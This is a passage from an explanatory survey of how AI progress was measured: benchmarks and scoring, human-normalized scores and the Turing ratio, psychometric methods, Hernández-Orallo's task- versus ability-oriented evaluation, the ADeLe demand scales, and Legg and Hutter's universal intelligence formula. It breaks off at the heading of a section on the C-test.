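# Early Frameworks for Modeling and Measuring Progress in Artificial Intelligence

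## How AI progress was measured before 2020

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines able to do what people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or playing chess. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined it in much the same terms in 1968. Under this definition, researchers can measure progress by checking how well the best machine does each task, and before 2020 most of them did so. A smaller group thought this method left out too much, and from the late 1990s onward they proposed their own definitions, formulas and maps.

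Evaluation took time to become normal in AI research. At ICAIL, a conference on AI and law, more than 60 per cent of papers in 1987 contained no evaluation; by 2011 the share had fallen to 20 per cent. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who had worked on tests of machine intelligence since the 1990s, cites these figures in *AI Evaluation* (2016). He concludes that a lack of testing is no longer the problem, and is concerned instead about the disorder among existing tests.

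### The vocabulary of scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. It works like a school spelling test, where every pupil gets the same fifty words and the teacher marks them by the same rule. Each problem, like each word on the test, is called an item. A performance metric is a number that measures how well a system did. For a pupil it might be the percentage of words spelled correctly, and for a courier the minutes spent on each parcel. The state of the art is the best result anyone has reached, like the world record in the 100 metres.

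Three more terms concern what goes into a system. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure. Training data are the examples from which a system learns. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system, and two systems may achieve the same result with very different amounts of it.

Most benchmarks have many items, so someone must decide how to turn many results into one. Hernández-Orallo writes the usual choice, the average, like this:

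Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here π is the system, M is the set of problems, and μ is one problem in M. E[R(π, μ)] is the average result expected from the system over many attempts at that problem, p(μ) is the problem's weight, and the sum runs over all problems in M. In the spelling test, every word has a weight of 1/50.

An average of benchmark results means little unless the results share a scale. For example, a benchmark might have two equally weighted problems, one scored from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 10,000. If system A scores 0.9 and 5,000 and system B scores 0.1 and 5,100, B has the higher average, about 2,550 to A's 2,500, despite doing far worse on the first problem. Dividing each result by its maximum reverses the order, giving A 0.70 and B about 0.31. Many machine-learning researchers concluded that nobody should average across datasets. Hernández-Orallo thought that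 too strict, since researchers can often find a common unit, such as the cost in euros of each kind of error.

### The best score by year

Once a benchmark has existed for a few years, its scores can be plotted on a graph by year. Each dot is a published system, a line joins the record scores, and a horizontal line often marks human performance. In the late 2010s, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, and the Stanford AI Index both gathered such scores from many benchmarks.

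A line joining record scores can never fall, and if enough teams try the same small test, luck alone will push it up a little. The line also flattens as it nears a perfect score, which a casual reader may mistake for a shortage of ideas in the field when the benchmark just has no hard problems left.

A graph of benchmark records over time does not show the resources used to achieve each score. Suppose the record on a photograph-labelling benchmark rises from 80 to 85 per cent. If the new system used a hundred times as much compute as the old one, the gain may owe little to a better algorithm. If both systems used the same machine and training data, much of the gain came from a better algorithm. In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), Miles Brundage made this point about machine vision, where the best result on an average home computer and the best result on the world's largest computer cluster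 are useful for different purposes. He suggested that people speak of "states of the art" in the plural and record the hardware, data and human fine-tuning behind each one, in numbers where possible.

The graph also doesn't show whether the record-holder can do anything else. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not play checkers, an example from IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* Hernández-Orallo lists when machines overtook most people at various tasks: calculation in the nineteenth century, cryptography in the 1940s, chess in the 1990s and Texas hold 'em poker in the 2010s. He points out that no system on the list could do all of these tasks, or learn to. Engineers could imitate breadth with what he calls the "big switch", a program that identifies the problem and applies a ready-made solution.

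Tests that reward breadth had the same weakness on a larger scale. In the General Game Playing competition, programs receive the rules of a game only when play begins. The Arcade Learning Environment tests programs on a collection of Atari video games. Hernández-Orallo judged that many programs that did well in one would be helpless in the other.

A high score on a benchmark may not carry over to new problems of the same kind. When the problems are few and public, researchers study them and their systems end up incorporating what the researchers learned, so the score reflects the researchers' knowledge as well as the system's ability. Hernández-Orallo's main example is the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets from which machine-learning researchers typically chose ten or twenty for a paper. They also chose which rival algorithms to run and had little reason to tune them carefully,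 so he regarded many of the resulting claims of superiority as dubious. He preferred using more problems to repeating trials, since 200 problems tried once give more information than 20 problems tried ten times, though they take more work to prepare.

Comparing results across benchmarks is harder still. A system that scores 90 per cent on one benchmark and a system that scores 60 per cent on another may be equally good, or the second may be far better, because the percentages don't show how hard the items were. Replacing benchmarks makes this worse. When systems solve a benchmark, sometimes by exploiting a statistical shortcut in the data, researchers introduce a more complex one, and scores start again near the bottom. Hernández-Orallo (2020) called this cycle "challenge-solve-and-replace" in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*. Tournament results are also hard to compare across years,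 since this year's champion and last year's may have faced different opponents. Organisers can link the two years by keeping old entrants in the contest, but newcomers may then specialise in beating them.

### Putting the typical person at zero

One approach is to express every result relative to human performance. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imitation game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Others later turned the game into an actual test, the Turing test. A machine either passes or fails, so the test does little to measure progress far below or far above human level.

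Hassan Masum, Steffen Christensen and Franz Oppacher proposed a graded measure that would keep working beyond human level in *The Turing Ratio* (2003), which followed a 2002 conference paper. As Hernández-Orallo describes the scale, a human of median skill scores zero, stronger machines score above zero, and weaker ones score below.

Comparing programs with the median person puts their performance on different tasks on one scale. One method divides a program's pace by the median person's and takes the base-10 logarithm. This puts the median person at zero, as several other methods do, and makes each step of 1 a tenfold difference. If the median person proofreads 10 pages an hour, a program that proofreads 1 page an hour scores −1, one that proofreads 10 scores 0, and one that proofreads 100 scores 1. If the median person solves 4 chess puzzles an hour, a program that solves 4,000 scores 3.

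Many games produce only wins and losses, not a quantity like pages per hour. Masum and colleagues therefore also derived talent levels from pairwise comparisons, much as chess federations do, usually with the Elo system. Under Elo, a player rated A can expect a share of the points equal to 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) against a player rated B. A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected share of about 0.76, whether the players are people or programs.

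A person or machine that does well at one task may be useless at others, so Masum and colleagues added task breadth, which weights each Turing ratio by how common and how important its task is. In the example above, a program with both skills gets an overall score of 2 if the tasks have equal weights. If proofreading counts for nine tenths and chess puzzles for one tenth, the same program scores 1.2. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) objected that the Turing ratio left open which tasks belong in the set and how broad and important each one is, which they considered among the central problems of any intelligence test. Masum and colleagues had acknowledged that these questions were open.

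Human-normalized scores, which measure results on a scale fixed by human performance, became common anyway, apparently without influence from the Turing ratio. When the AI company DeepMind reported on its Atari-playing program in 2015, it set random play at 0 and a professional human tester at 100 per cent. If random play earns 200 points in some game, the tester 1,200 and the program 2,200, the program scores (2,200 − 200) / (1,200 − 200), or 200 per cent. These scores are unreliable where people barely beat chance. If the tester earned only 210 points in the same game, a program with 300 would score 1,000 per cent.

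Canaan and colleagues (2019) raised a deeper objection, to comparing machines with people at all. They examined claims of machine victories in board games and video games and argued that AI systems vary too widely for any game to offer a fair match with people. They concluded that an AI could be human-level in a meaningful sense only if it were human or very nearly so, in body and social setting as well as in mind. That conclusion seems stronger than most uses of a human baseline require. For example, a program does not need a body for someone to test whether it proofreads faster than a person. But the objection does count against treating a high score in one game as a sign of human-like ability in general.

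### What psychologists already had

Psychologists had faced a similar difficulty with people long before. Psychometrics is the science of measuring mental abilities and other psychological traits with tests. *Measuring the intelligence of a machine* (Fievet, 2005) traces its first intelligence test to 1905, when the French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon set out to measure the intellectual maturity of children. Modern tests report an intelligence quotient (IQ) on a scale where the adult average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. A score of 115 is therefore higher than about 84 per cent of adults' scores. Psychologists also use people's results to estimate how difficult each test item is. The simplest method uses the share of people who solve the item, and item response theory refines this by estimating difficulty and ability together.

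The psychologists' other tool was factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a small number of hidden quantities behind a large table of test results. When several hundred people take tests in vocabulary, reading, mazes and the mental rotation of shapes, those who do well in vocabulary tend to do well in reading, and those who do well in mazes tend to do well in rotation. Verbal and spatial scores are also correlated, but more weakly. Factor analysis would probably find one factor behind the verbal tests, another behind the spatial tests, and a more general factor behind both. Because the method yields only numbers, the researcher has to name the factors and argue that each one corresponds to a cognitive ability, meaning a property that helps a person across a range of information-processing tasks.

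The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which takes its name from the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges such findings on three levels. At the top stands a single general factor, *g*, which plays some part in every mental task. Below it come the broad abilities. Hernández-Orallo's version has ten:

- crystallised intelligence, or acquired knowledge
- fluid intelligence, or reasoning about unfamiliar problems
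- quantitative reasoning
- reading and writing
- short-term memory
- long-term storage and retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- processing speed
- speed of decision and reaction

The bottom level holds many narrow abilities, such as spelling, which falls under reading and writing. Hernández-Orallo noticed that the middle level resembles the table of contents of an AI textbook, with chapters on reasoning, learning, perception and language. Brundage took this as a hint that AI progress could be modeled in layers, with single tasks at the bottom and general intelligence at the top, but he doubted that the two hierarchies would match exactly.

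A test item may not reveal the same ability in a machine as in a person, because psychologists worked out which items reveal which abilities by testing people. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of under 1,000 lines that averaged about 96 over twelve IQ tests, close to the human average, with individual scores ranging from 59 to 112.5. The program used a "big switch", which chose among routines written for kinds of question the two had seen beforehand, and they stated that it was not intelligent.

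### The proposals in order of date

- 1998, the C-test, by Hernández-Orallo: can mathematics fix the difficulty of a puzzle, without a count of how many people fail it?
- 2007, universal intelligence, by Legg and Hutter: can one formula define intelligence for any agent, human or not?
- 2013, Katja Grace's study of algorithmic progress: how much of the improvement came from better algorithms, and how much from faster hardware?
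- 2015, Brundage's model: can hardware, data and human effort together explain the pace of progress?
- 2016, item response theory for machine learning: which items are hard, and which systems are able?
- 2017, Hernández-Orallo's *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, the journal version of his 2016 paper: should a test measure a task or an ability?
- 2018, a fuller account of costs: what did each score take in data, compute and human work?
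- 2018, the atlas of intelligence: can people, animals and machines share one map?
- 2020, links from benchmarks to occupations: which human abilities, and so which jobs, does progress on a benchmark touch?

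## Testing tasks versus testing abilities

Psychologists try to measure abilities, while AI researchers before 2020 mostly measured performance on tasks. Hernández-Orallo traced the difference to two definitions of AI and argued that the field needed both kinds of test. He first made the case in a 2014 summer school lecture, then in the article *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, published in *Artificial Intelligence Review* in 2017.

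Minsky defined AI in 1968 in terms of tasks, as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, defined it as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". In lecture slides that the Spanish Association for Artificial Intelligence has put online (AEPIA, 2022), Hernández-Orallo called McCarthy's definition more ambitious and Minsky's more pragmatic. He added that, on Minsky's view, machines need not be intelligent.

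Under Minsky's definition, evaluators can test a translation program by giving it texts and marking the translations. This is task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system performs one defined task. Under McCarthy's definition, evaluators must find out whether the machine is intelligent, and good translations aren't enough evidence because engineers may have built the program only to translate. Testing for intelligence requires ability-oriented evaluation, which measures a general property that helps a system across many tasks, including tasks for which nobody prepared it.

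Hernández-Orallo thought that AI had succeeded partly by ignoring intelligence. A machine with one function often performs it more predictably than a person. But once a machine solves a task without anything like full intelligence, people tend to stop counting the task as AI, which researchers call the "AI effect". Hernández-Orallo also gave the engineers much of the credit. He thought it was the research team behind Deep Blue that defeated Kasparov, with the help of a powerful computer.

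Under Minsky's definition, AI's progress from mechanical calculation to poker is impressive. Under McCarthy's, researchers could not agree whether machines had become more intelligent in fifty years or had only gained computing power. Hernández-Orallo was bothered most that no existing test could settle the argument. To show what was missing, he defined AI without the word "intelligence", as making machines do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand", an ability the usual benchmarks don't test.

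### How the choice of problems picks the winner

Both kinds of test need problems, and the choice of problems can decide which system scores higher. In Hernández-Orallo's formula for average performance, Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], M is the set of problems and p here is the probability of meeting each one. Suppose a hotel is choosing between two office assistants, A and B, and has tried both on three problems.

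| Problem | A's expected result | B's expected result | Equal probabilities | This hotel's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering guests' emails | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.7 |
| Translating the menu | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Drawing up the staff rota | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.1 |

With equal probabilities, A scores (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.53, and B scores 0.60, so B ranks higher. With the hotel's own probabilities, A scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.75 and B still scores 0.60, so A ranks higher, though neither system has changed. If menus and rotas split the remaining work equally, A moves ahead once emails make up more than about 45 per cent of the work.

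An average is only one way to combine results. The worst-case score is a system's lowest expected result on any problem, here 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. The best-case score is the highest, 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. A hotel that cannot tolerate a bad rota should compare worst-case scores. Hernández-Orallo noticed that researchers who pick the problems for testing their own method may in effect report a best-case score as an average.

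Although the winner depends on p, Hernández-Orallo argued that some methods can be better than others on average, because real problems arise from sources such as physical laws and living creatures, which make regular patterns more likely than random ones. He was answering researchers who had concluded from the "no free lunch" theorems that no system is really better than another. These theorems show that no method beats any other on average over all possible problems, but they require that M contain every possible problem and that shuffling the problems leave their probabilities unchanged. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 would then be as likely to continue with 731 as with 10, and nobody could do better than guess. Even when regular patterns are more likely, the tester has to choose an M and a p that match the intended use.

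### Judges, benchmarks and opponents

If a program is simple enough, an expert can read the code and prove how it will behave without testing it. Hernández-Orallo calls this white-box evaluation, and it works for noughts and crosses and for checkers, which Jonathan Schaeffer solved. Most AI systems had become too complex and unpredictable for it, so researchers used black-box evaluation, judging a system only by its behaviour. Hernández-Orallo sorts these tests into human discrimination, problem benchmarks and peer confrontation.

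In human discrimination, people observe or question a system and reach a verdict, as in the Turing test. A yearly version, the Loebner Prize, began in 1991. In 2014 the organisers of a similar event at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot, Eugene, had passed because it had convinced 33 per cent of 30 judges that it was human, above their threshold of 30 per cent. Hernández-Orallo called the publicity preposterous, since the result barely differed from earlier ones. The test is all or nothing, does not separate one ability from another, and needs human judges every time, and a chatbot with no intelligence can do well on it.

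He still saw uses for human judges where human likeness is the goal. A video-game maker may well want believable opponents, and judges can assess believability without treating it as intelligence. The BotPrize, a contest that began in 2008, rewards the most believable bot. Programs and people play a shooting game together, and the human players carry a "judging gun" as well as their weapons. Critics objected that players who are busy staying alive make poor judges, so in 2014 the organisers added third-person judges through a crowdsourcing platform.

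In a problem benchmark, the tester runs each system on a collection of problems, so the average formula applies directly. In peer confrontation, systems play against each other, so opponents take the place of problems. In a league of ten chess programs, for example, each program's problems are the other nine programs.

A result in peer confrontation therefore depends on the other participants. In a simulation by Hernández-Orallo, each of 2,000 agents played against 50 teams. When he then used the eight best agents, the average reward fell and the results spread out more widely, so both the difficulty of the test and its power to separate good agents from bad ones had changed with the participants. Since competitors learn to beat any fixed set of opponents, he suggested generating new ones by program, and giving them extra information about the match if they were too weak.

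### Evaluation overfitting and two remedies

Benchmarks have a similar weakness when the problems are few and public. For example, a benchmark might consist of 20 number series, 20 mazes and 10 anagrams. A "big switch" with a routine for each kind could solve nearly all 50 puzzles but could not solve a crossword.

Few teams are so blunt, but years of work on the same 50 puzzles can have a similar effect, which researchers call evaluation overfitting. Researchers fit their methods to the quirks of the test, much as a program in ordinary overfitting fits the quirks of its training examples too closely.

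Hernández-Orallo's first remedy is a problem generator, a program that produces fresh problems at test time. It can vary or distort existing problems, or build new ones from a grammar, a set of rules for combining parts. If each rule has a probability, the grammar also fixes p. But generators may produce unusable "Frankenstein" problems, and in fields such as pedestrian detection the problems have to resemble real streets. He also wanted organisers to publish their scoring method and a few sample problems but keep M and p secret. If they kept the problems secret even after the test, they could reuse them years later to measure progress.

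When M is large or generated, no one can run every problem. If organisers use the most probable problems, developers will soon guess which ones those are. Drawing problems at random according to p is safer, but many trials then test near-duplicates. Hernández-Orallo's second remedy is to sample by diversity or difficulty.

To sample by diversity, the tester describes each problem by a few features, groups similar problems into clusters, and draws the same number from each. The tester then weights each cluster's success rate by the cluster's size. Suppose one cluster has 110 problems and another has 20, and the tester draws ten from each. A system solves nine from the large cluster and two from the small one. The plain average is 0.55, but the weighted estimate for the whole collection is (110 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.2) / 130, or about 0.79.

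A tester who samples by difficulty concentrates on problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the system, because those reveal the most about it. An adaptive test does this by giving a harder problem after a success and an easier one after a failure. Psychologists had long used such tests on people, but Hernández-Orallo found that none of the AI benchmarks in his survey was adaptive. Sampling by difficulty requires a way to measure difficulty. Psychologists measure it by how many people fail an item, but Hernández-Orallo preferred to calculate it from the problem itself where possible.

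### What an ability is

All these remedies improve the measurement of a task, and Hernández-Orallo thought a good task test was right for a driverless car or a medical device. It isn't enough for a household robot, a personal assistant or an artificial pet, because the owner will ask for things the maker never foresaw. A buyer therefore wants to know what the machine can learn to do. Someone who trains a robot for six months may also want to know whether it has developed, as a parent would with a child, and testing it on a fixed list of chores would show that only in part.

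He defined a cognitive ability much as psychologists do, by the variety of mental tasks it helps a person do well. People without the ability therefore do worse on those tasks, though having it doesn't guarantee success. Driving, for example, requires spatial ability, but a person with excellent spatial ability may never have learned to drive.

In his terms, a task is an instrument and an ability is a construct, a property that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. A teacher can time a pupil solving a maze, for example, but can only infer the pupil's spatial ability. Before anyone could make that inference, someone had to propose that spatial ability exists, decide which exercises require it, and check that people who do well on some of them tend to do well on the others. If the proposal is wrong, the record of how the pupil did on the maze is still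 correct, but the claim about the pupil's spatial ability is not.

By this standard, a contest named after an ability may still test a task. Hernández-Orallo's example is the planning competition, in which programs must solve planning problems. The programs cannot work out for themselves when a situation calls for a plan. Researchers decide that and add a planning module wherever they think one is needed. For the program, planning is the goal of the exercise rather than a resource it uses to reach other goals.

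### A program that takes IQ tests

Some psychologists proposed using their existing tests of abilities on machines. In 2011, after IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged it to take a battery of IQ tests. The challenge had two levels, and the programmers could see the types of question beforehand only at the first. Detterman would count a machine as truly intelligent only if it passed the second.

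Sanghi and Dowe had already shown in 2003 why the second level mattered. Hernández-Orallo reprints the scores of their big-switch program test by test:

| Test, from lowest score to highest | Human average | Program's score |
|---|---|---|
| IQ Test Labs | 80–120 | 59 |
| Norwegian IQ test | 100 | 60 |
| Testedich | 100 | 84 |
| Eight Eysenck tests | 90–110 | 95, 101, 103.25, 107.5 (three times), 110, 112.5 |
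| A.C.E. | 100 | 108 |
| All twelve together | 92–108 | 96.27 |

The program's average score was close to a typical person's, but its scores on separate tests varied more than a person's usually would. It averaged about 106 on the A.C.E. test and the eight Eysenck tests, and about 68 on the other three, a gap of about two and a half standard deviations. A person who scored 106 on one IQ test would be very unlikely to score 60 on the next, since people's results on different IQ tests tend to agree. The three tests probably contained kinds of questions for which the program had no routine. If its scores reflected a general ability, they should have been more consistent across tests.

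Human IQ tests are designed for people. Most require the subject to read instructions in ordinary language. More seriously, the link between test items and abilities is based on human results. A person who continues a letter series correctly has probably noticed a pattern and can probably notice others, but a program may contain only a rule for letter series. *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo's later chapter in an OECD volume on AI and skills, concludes that human tests cannot be used directly for ability-oriented evaluation of AI, though parts of them may be worth adapting.

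The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and his colleague Bettina Schimanski proposed that excelling at every established and validated intelligence test is necessary and sufficient for being intelligent. They later widened this standard to cover creativity and mechanical ability. The 2003 program's results refute the weaker idea that an average score shows average intelligence, but they don't refute this proposal, because the program excelled at no test and did badly on three. Hernández-Orallo worried that, under the stronger proposal, examiners would keep choosing tests that are hard for machines. They would replace the battery each time a machine passed, much as websites replace the distorted letters used to block bots once software can read them.

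Tests for animals looked like a possible alternative, since experimenters use rewards instead of written instructions. But many of these tests, such as memory tests, would be trivial for machines, and machines would fail others that involve moving around in the real world.

### A difference of degree

Hernández-Orallo contrasted tasks with abilities for most of his argument but then treated the difference as one of degree. He argued that a task is already a class of problems, since "playing chess" covers an enormous number of positions. Merging chess with draughts and Go gives the class of board games, and adding card games and video games gives a broader class. The merging can continue until the class contains every cognitive task. Each broader class corresponds to a more general ability, and the broadest corresponds to general intelligence.

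However, breadth alone cannot explain what is wrong with the big switch, because a program with a thousand routines covers a broad class of tasks but still fails outside it. A tester also needs to know whether results on some problems predict results on others that nobody built the system to solve. A new problem may resemble the old ones closely or hardly at all, so there is no sharp line between problems a system was prepared for and problems it was not. But a tester can measure this carry-over by holding some tasks back, which makes the distinction useful in practice.

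The other difficulty is deciding which abilities exist. The psychologist Edwin Boring remarked in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, and a sceptic could say the same of every ability on a psychologist's list. To define abilities more rigorously, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues developed "universal psychometrics", which aims to measure people, animals, machines and groups of them within one framework. In this framework, an ability is a property of a class of tasks that researchers define in terms of computation, so the ability does not depend on which subjects took the test. Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) has the same scope. Its chapter *From Tasks to Tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017) starts from the premise that a task needs a precise definition before anyone can use it to measure something.

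A precise definition of an ability still depends on human choices. If a researcher includes mazes and map-reading in the class for spatial ability but leaves out packing a suitcase, a machine that is good with maps will get a high spatial score. The researcher also has to set p, which can determine which system scores higher, as in the hotel example. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence avoids drawing a boundary by including all computable environments, but this applies only at the very top of the hierarchy.

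### Eighteen scales for language models

Hernández-Orallo returned to the problem when large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text, made it urgent. These models could attempt almost any written task but failed at some unexpected ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), for which he was the corresponding author, proposed a set of scales and a test battery called ADeLe, named for its annotated demand levels. The project draws directly on his earlier book, *The Measure of All Minds*, which the ADeLe Team cites in a 2026 account for the idea that people, animals and machines share a moderate number of basic capabilities.

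The ADeLe Team fixed its list of abilities in advance instead of deriving it from test results through factor analysis, which it notes had given unstable answers for language models. One analysis in 2023 found three factors, another that year found one, and a third in 2025 found two. Factor analysis detects an ability only if the tested systems differ in it. If every model can spell, no spelling factor appears, and the next generation of models may produce a different list. Psychologists rarely face this problem because the human population changes far more slowly.

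ADeLe has 18 demand scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure other sources of difficulty. Volume is how long a competent person would need to answer, and atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question already appears in books or online. Atypicality is an attempt to deal with preparation, since a model may have memorised a familiar question. A further measure records how hard it is to guess the answer.

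Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with a written description and three sample questions for every level. A standard puzzle that asks where Sally will look for a marble Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The group had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which gave 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and then settled on a joint rating. The model's agreement with them averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

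To measure an ability, the researchers run a model on the questions and plot its success rate against the demand level. At each level, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. They fit a falling curve to the results, and the model's ability is the level at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and got 62 per cent of the relevant questions right. If a tester repeated the hardest of those questions 500 times, the model's average would drop below 40 per cent, but its ability would stay at 4.3.

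This removes much of the difficulty with p. In the hotel example, changing the mix of emails and rotas changed the winner, whereas changing the mix of easy and hard questions on a demand scale does not change the measured ability. Evaluators instead have to choose which scales to use and how to word each level.

The group used the same scales to check what existing benchmarks measure. A Chinese civil service exam that appears in AI benchmarks as a test of logical reasoning also made considerable demands on almost every other ability. The ADeLe Team later compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those that the questions measured by the team's criteria. For nine benchmarks, the two lists had nothing in common.

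### How well the scales predict

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, from Babbage-002, which answered about 10 per cent of the questions correctly, to OpenAI's o1, which answered 84 per cent. Larger models scored higher on knowledge. Models that reason in steps before answering did better on logic and mathematics. They also did better on modelling other minds, which surprised the group, though only about 300 questions tested that ability.

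They also trained a simple statistical program for each model to predict, from a question's 19 ratings, whether the model would answer correctly. The program's score is the probability that it rates a random question the model got right as a likelier success than a random question the model got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the models, with more weight on the stronger ones, the score was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks the program had not seen, and 0.75 for whole benchmarks it had not seen.

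On familiar tasks, a language model that the group trained to make the same predictions from the question text also scored 0.84, but its training took 300 hours, compared with four seconds for the scales. On unseen tasks it fell to 0.79. The scales were therefore useful mainly on unfamiliar material, where a measure of ability ought to help. Their score still fell considerably on new benchmarks, to 0.75, and the drop was largest for reasoning models. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the battery, particularly a shortage of very hard questions. The best models often succeeded even at level 5, so an ability above 5 is an extrapolation.

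The predictions support the demand ratings more directly than they support the 18 abilities. The statistical program uses ratings of the questions and learns a separate rule for each model, without using the model's ability profile. Zhou and colleagues also report that 11 broad scales, or even the six most informative ones, predict about as well as the full set. Some scales overlap, and ratings for abstraction correlate at more than 0.8 with ratings on two others. The ADeLe Team concedes that the initial choice of taxonomy matters little, provided that researchers test it against real results and select the useful scales. On that view, the list of abilities can be a convenient set of predictors without describing how the models work inside.

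In June 2025, the OECD published AI capability scales on which experts use their judgment to assign each level. The ADeLe Team considers its own method, which relies on test results, more robust, but acknowledges that the OECD's is simpler and useful for policymakers.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Nature* in April 2026 under the same title. By then, other researchers had begun to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) describes each question with 16 of the ratings and uses them to pick smaller test sets that cost less to run. This is close to Hernández-Orallo's sampling by diversity, which also begins by describing each problem with a few features. In the post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the ADeLe researchers looks forward to scales for propensities, or what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

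A few weeks after the ADeLe preprint, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, proposed rating a model by how long people take to do the hardest tasks it can manage. The ADeLe Team notes that this resembles its volume scale, but METR timed people on actual tasks, mostly in software, and did not start from a psychologist's list of abilities. METR's measure became far better known, partly because a single number is easy to grasp. The ADeLe Team replies that a single dimension predicts and explains less than several.

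Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, apply ability-oriented evaluation to awareness, by which they mean a system's capacity to take in, store and use information to reach its goals. They also want profiles with several dimensions and results that predict performance on tasks, but they doubt that one fixed set of tests can suit every machine. Biologists test crows and octopuses differently because the animals live such different lives. The three researchers think a swarm of delivery robots and a language model need different tests too, even if the results go into comparable profiles.

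## Formal definitions of intelligence as yardsticks

A tester who measures abilities instead of tasks must still decide which abilities matter. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to remove that decision with one equation that would rate any agent, human or not. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) rejected the idea of a universal scale and offered a different equation and a set of puzzles called ARC, which became one of the most closely watched tests in AI.

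### Environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter condensed about 70 informal definitions into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program, and an environment is whatever it acts in, such as a game. The environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. A tester cannot explain a goal to a dog or a simple program but can reward it for doing the right thing, as animal trainers do with food.

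One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses whether the toss will produce zero, one or two heads, and a right guess wins both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is to always guess one, which wins 50 cents a round on average. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

Legg and Hutter write V for the total reward an agent can expect in an environment, capped at 1. They include every environment that a computer could simulate, from the coin game to chess. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight.

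### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight in their measure, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best bet. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. IQ tests count 10 as the correct answer, so they reward people for preferring the simpler rule. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward the same preference.

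To measure simplicity they used Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros is long, but a very short program can print it, so its complexity is low. A trillion random digits have no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program that prints them is about as long as the string. If K(μ) is the complexity of environment μ, each extra bit halves the weight:

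Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of agent π, and the sum runs over all environments. Suppose there were only three, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3. Real environments need much longer programs, but small numbers are easier to follow.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the lit button | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
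| Alternate between two buttons | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Find the way out of a maze | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |

A scores 1/2, and B scores 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Success in the simplest environment therefore counts for more than success in the other two combined. If the list continued with one environment at each higher complexity and B mastered all of them, B's total would approach 1/2 but never pass it.

Specialised programs do badly on this measure. Legg and Hutter expected Deep Blue to have very low universal intelligence, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have been rewarded, and usually repeats the best one, should score higher, since it would do slightly better than chance in almost every environment.

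Planning ahead also raises the score. In another of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can either rest for a small reward or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn for a larger one. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that looks two turns ahead climbs. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that could explain what it has seen so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

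The weights reflect an environment's complexity rather than its difficulty. A complex environment would still be easy if it gave the maximum reward whatever the agent did. Legg and Hutter used complexity anyway because Occam's razor concerns how simple an explanation of the world is, not how hard it is to do well there.

### The C-test

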